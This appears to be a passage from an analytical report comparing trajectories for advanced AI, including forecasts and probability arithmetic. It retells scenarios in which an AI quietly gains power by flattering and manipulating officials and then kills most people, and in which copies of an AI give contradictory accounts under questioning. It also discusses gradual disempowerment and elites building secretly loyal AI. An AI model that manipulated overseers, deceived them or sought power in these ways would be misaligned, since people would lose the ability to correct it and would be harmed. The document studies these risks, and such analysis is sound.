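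Agent-5 gains power quietly, by giving officials such good advice that losing it would feel like losing both a laptop and a best friend. By mid-2028 it still needs permission for important decisions, but the authorities nearly always agree. It persuades the American armed forces that China is building terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI persuades China's leaders of the same thing about America. Both countries set up special zones where people build factories, following the AI's instructions through smart glasses. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. People are obsolete by 2029, though they live very well on a universal income. In 2030 the AI kills nearly all of them because they are in its way.

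People in this story lose effective authority well before the machines can manage without them. In the scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people could have kept control, a year before the robot factories are large enough for the machines to be self-sufficient. An agreement to stop once machines became self-sufficient would therefore have taken effect too late.

Delegation also becomes more attractive when events move faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a scenario in which the past century's progress happens in ten years. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of thirteen days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Leaders with so little time would have a good reason to let a machine decide.

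This trajectory needs more to go wrong than the others. Research has to speed up despite slow experiments and scarce compute, the machines have to develop harmful aims, their overseers have to miss or ignore this, and robots have to multiply. Anthropic's Jack Clark illustrates how harmful aims could develop gradually. If a method for giving AI the right aims were 99.9% accurate, and each generation of machines passed its errors on to the next, accuracy would fall to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. This calculation assumes nobody corrects the errors, and regular checks could prevent most of the decline.

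*AI 2027* has been a fairly accurate forecast so far. Lifland and colleagues, two of whom helped write it, estimated in August 2026 that events were moving at about 70% to 90% of its pace. The scenario correctly predicted that the automation of programming would be the main development of early 2026, and was about right that Chinese models would be six months behind. But it wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI projects into one by the middle of the year, and it assumed AI companies would be more secure against hackers than they were. Its biggest error was overestimating how concerned the public would be about AI by now.

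In August, the authors thought reality lagged furthest behind the scenario in how much AI was speeding up research. METR's assessment of Anthropic two months later suggests that the gap may be smaller. In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI has doubled the speed of algorithmic progress by the end of 2026. About half of AI progress there comes from algorithms and the rest from compute, so overall progress would be about 1.5 times as fast. METR's main estimate for Anthropic is 1.9, or 1.4 with other companies' models included. The comparison is rough because METR measured the change since October 2025, whereas the scenario compares progress with what it would have been without AI.

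The robot forecast looks much less plausible. A million robots a month at the end of 2028 is 12 million a year, more than even Denain and Rivière's optimistic estimate for humanoids two years later. The scenario also includes other kinds of robots and has a superintelligence managing the factories. Still, very fast change seems more likely in research and politics than in mining and manufacturing.

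### People lose influence gradually

People could also lose control of their future gradually, without an intelligence explosion or a hostile machine. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment. Companies and then governments stop needing people's work, and officials come to follow the machines' recommendations. People could reverse almost any one of these steps, but reversing all of them together becomes harder every year.

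Sienicki and Sienicki divide this process into a transfer of authority, a loss of people's ability to act, and the loss of any realistic way to regain that ability. Evidence of the first step doesn't show that the last has happened. A city council that lets AI plan its bus routes has transferred some authority, but the next council can take it back as long as someone else can plan the routes.

This trajectory requires that most human work lose its value, that governments stop serving people whose work they no longer need, and that voters fail to prevent this while they still have power. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the first condition because they expect people to keep moving to work that machines cannot yet do.

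Current tests would not necessarily reveal a gradual loss of influence, because a model could pass all of them and still replace most of a country's workforce. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks and notes that leading companies typically test their models for abilities linked to sudden loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

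The early stages would also look much like a world in which progress levels off, since people in both would use AI for more and more things. To tell them apart, governments would have to track workers' share of income, the share of taxes that comes from work, and how often officials overrule AI advice and turn out to be right. There is little sign yet of a broad change, apart from weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI, and governments still rely heavily on taxes on work.

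### A few people control the machines

In this trajectory, developers learn how to make AI do what its owners want, so the machines never take over. Instead, the people who control them become very powerful. Machines that follow orders replace the soldiers and officials who might have refused, and everyone else depends on the few people in command.

The AI Futures Project's "slowdown" ending shows how a sensible response to a dangerous machine could lead to this. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers isolate the copies of Agent-4 and question them separately, and the copies contradict each other. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a more transparent model. To stay ahead of China, the president forces five rival American companies to give up their most advanced AI projects and sell most of their chips to OpenBrain. The sales raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute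 from 20% to 50%.

In the scenario, a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the most powerful AI. Some members think about seizing power, for example by having the AI secretly build its successors to be loyal to them. To guard against this, the committee lets all members read each other's conversations with the AI. That might protect the members from each other, but it doesn't protect people outside the committee. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* sums up the scenario's two outcomes as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The AI Futures Project recommends neither course, although it thinks slowing down is the better one.

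A few people can gain this much power only if the machines obey them, nobody else has machines nearly as good, and the group stays united. Competition between companies or countries could prevent this, as could AI trained to obey the law rather than a particular person. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and chip production across several democracies before any group gets too far ahead.

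*AI 2027* assumed that one American company would dominate. By early 2026 this looked wrong, and AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two rivals a month behind. Such close competition makes control by a small group less likely for now, but a short lead would matter much more if progress sped up. At 50 times the normal speed, a company one month ahead would have a lead worth about four years of ordinary progress in algorithms.

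Other evidence points towards concentration. The supply of advanced chips already depends on a few companies, and one government's order led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide. The "few" might therefore be a few countries. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* warns that power may concentrate among model developers, chip suppliers and data centre owners, which would especially threaten the European Union's independence. It adds that freely available models help prevent this but need strong safeguards.

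### People limit or halt development

Governments or companies could agree to slow AI development, check each other's chips, and use the time to make the machines safe. The most detailed plan is *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent, and spreading power among more companies and countries. The United States and China would agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and each would verify that the other was complying.

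Even if this plan worked perfectly, people would come to depend heavily on machines. The economy would roughly double every year during the slowdown, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would have paid work. The plan is meant to keep people in control and the changes reversible, but it would not keep people economically necessary. A society that also wanted people to remain necessary would have to limit the use of AI as well as its development.

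A slowdown requires leaders who want one, a way to detect cheating, and an agreement made before countries depend too heavily on the machines they would have to restrict. Anthropic notes that verification for earlier arms treaties took decades to build. Small violations might be tolerable at first. *AI 2027* estimates that a country hiding chips with 5% of its former compute could do research at only about 5% of its former speed, though over many years the country that cheated more successfully would gain an advantage.

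Politics could prevent an agreement even with good technology, because a country with a lead can get an agreement more easily but has less reason to want one. In the scenario's race ending, China offers large concessions in return for a pause, and OpenBrain's leaders ask the American president why they should stop when they are winning.

Some critics do not want a slowdown. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology, for example by increasing inequality. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* instead recommends making society more resilient to cyberattacks and biological threats, though it acknowledges that governments have been reluctant to pay for this. Resilience would be useful on any of the six trajectories, but it would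 not replace a slowdown if machines improved faster than governments could strengthen their defences.

Despite calls from the public and AI companies' leaders for slower development, no binding international agreement existed by December 2026, and the tools for checking compliance with one were not ready.

### The conditions compared

This table shows how each condition affects the six courses. "Against" means the condition would make the course less likely or end it.

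| Condition | Progress levels off | People direct | Machines take over | Gradual loss | Control by a few | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research needs no people | Against | Against | Needed | Not needed | Helps | Against |
| Machines can maintain and multiply themselves | Against | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | Helps | Not needed |
| Most human work loses its value | Against | Not needed | Helps | Needed | Helps | Not needed |
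| People lose the skills to manage alone | Not needed | Against | Helps | Helps | Helps | Against |
| Machines settle most important decisions | Against | Against | Needed | Needed | Against | Against |
| Governments no longer need their citizens | Against | Not needed | Helps | Needed | Needed | Not needed |

A levelling off needs none of these conditions, but people would still depend heavily on AI, as they do on farm machinery. The conditions mostly determine whether people could end their dependence and who would have power over them while it lasted.

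Some of the entries are debatable. For instance, a small group might rule through machines that made nearly every decision, as long as the machines remained loyal and the group could still change its mind. Other entries depend on timing. People who lost their skills after agreeing to a slowdown might keep to the agreement, but people who had lost them before it would find it harder to give up any of the machines' help.

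### What the dated forecasts predict

AI forecasts usually give a date by which machines will be able to do something. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) estimates at least a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement. Clark does not expect this in 2026 and thinks the first examples may involve smaller models, because the most advanced ones are expensive to train.

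Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg, another founder, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). Clark, Hassabis and Legg all know the technology well, but they also helped found companies that benefit when people expect rapid progress.

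Some forecasts that seem to agree are about different things. Forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 95% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that parity here meant performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. A machine could pass those exams without being able to replace a professional in any of those fields.

The date in the title of *AI 2027*, which many people also misread, is the year its authors considered most likely for AGI. Their median estimates, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived, ranged from 2028 to 2035. They have since moved their forecasts both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lose all its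 human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

One of the group's methods is simple enough to check by hand. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. Kokotajlo estimated in August 2026 that u was 2, that u − 1 was doubling every five months, and that u would be 20 when the automated coder arrived. Getting u − 1 from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. If u was only 1.2 in August, the date moves to about May 2029. The forecast is therefore not very sensitive to the current speed-up, but it requires u − 1 to keep doubling at the same rate. Lifland and colleagues also assume that nobody deliberately slows progress, so their dates are not evidence about how likely a slowdown is.

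The automated coder comes closest to measuring dependence, because its definition compares losing the people with losing the machines. It marks parity, as defined earlier, in programming at one company. The other forecasts are about ability alone. Whether people come to rely on a capable machine also depends on what it costs, what alternatives they keep, and who can withdraw it. People could become heavily dependent on machines long before AGI, as they did on electricity, or long after it if companies were slow to adopt them.

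In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The combined answers gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should logically be much closer, and the gap suggests that even experts' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. The forecasts are also now old.

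### How to combine the conditions

The course in which machines take over can be broken into five steps:

1. AI systems come to do AI research without people.
2. Progress speeds up enough to produce machines far beyond human ability.
3. People hand important decisions to those machines.
4. The machines become able to run the economy without people.
5. Nobody takes the decisions back in time.

Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 70% chance of happening if all the earlier steps have happened. The chance of all five is then 0.7⁵, or about 17%. At 90% each, it is 59%. Two people who both think every step is likely could therefore give estimates of the outcome's probability that differ by more than a factor of three.

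Each step's probability should be estimated as if all the steps before it have happened. Someone might think there is a 30% chance overall that people will hand important decisions to machines, but a 70% chance if the machines give far better advice than any person. The 70% figure is the right one for the third step, because by then the machines already give that better advice. Using 30% would wrongly reduce the result from 17% to 7%.

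The number of steps also affects people's estimates. If someone split each of the five steps into two and gave all ten a 70% chance, the result would be less than 3%, even though the scenario would be the same. To match the five-step estimate, the smaller steps would need chances of about 84% each, but people are often reluctant to give high probabilities to a long series of claims. This can make detailed scenarios seem less likely than they are, though vivid details can also make them seem more likely.

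People could also permanently lose their influence through a machine takeover, a gradual decline, or control by a few. If each had a one-in-six chance (about 17%), the chance of at least one happening would be about 42% if they were independent, 50% if no two could happen together, and 17% if they always happened together.

The routes are probably not independent, because all three need very capable machines. Suppose such machines have a 70% chance of arriving, and each route then needs four more steps of its own, each with a 70% chance. If the routes are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one happens is about 39%.

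Sienicki and Sienicki point out that blocking a necessary step makes one route less likely but may leave others open. In this example, closing one of the three routes completely would reduce the total from 39% to about 30%. Halving the chance that such capable machines arrive would reduce it to about 20%, because all three routes need them.
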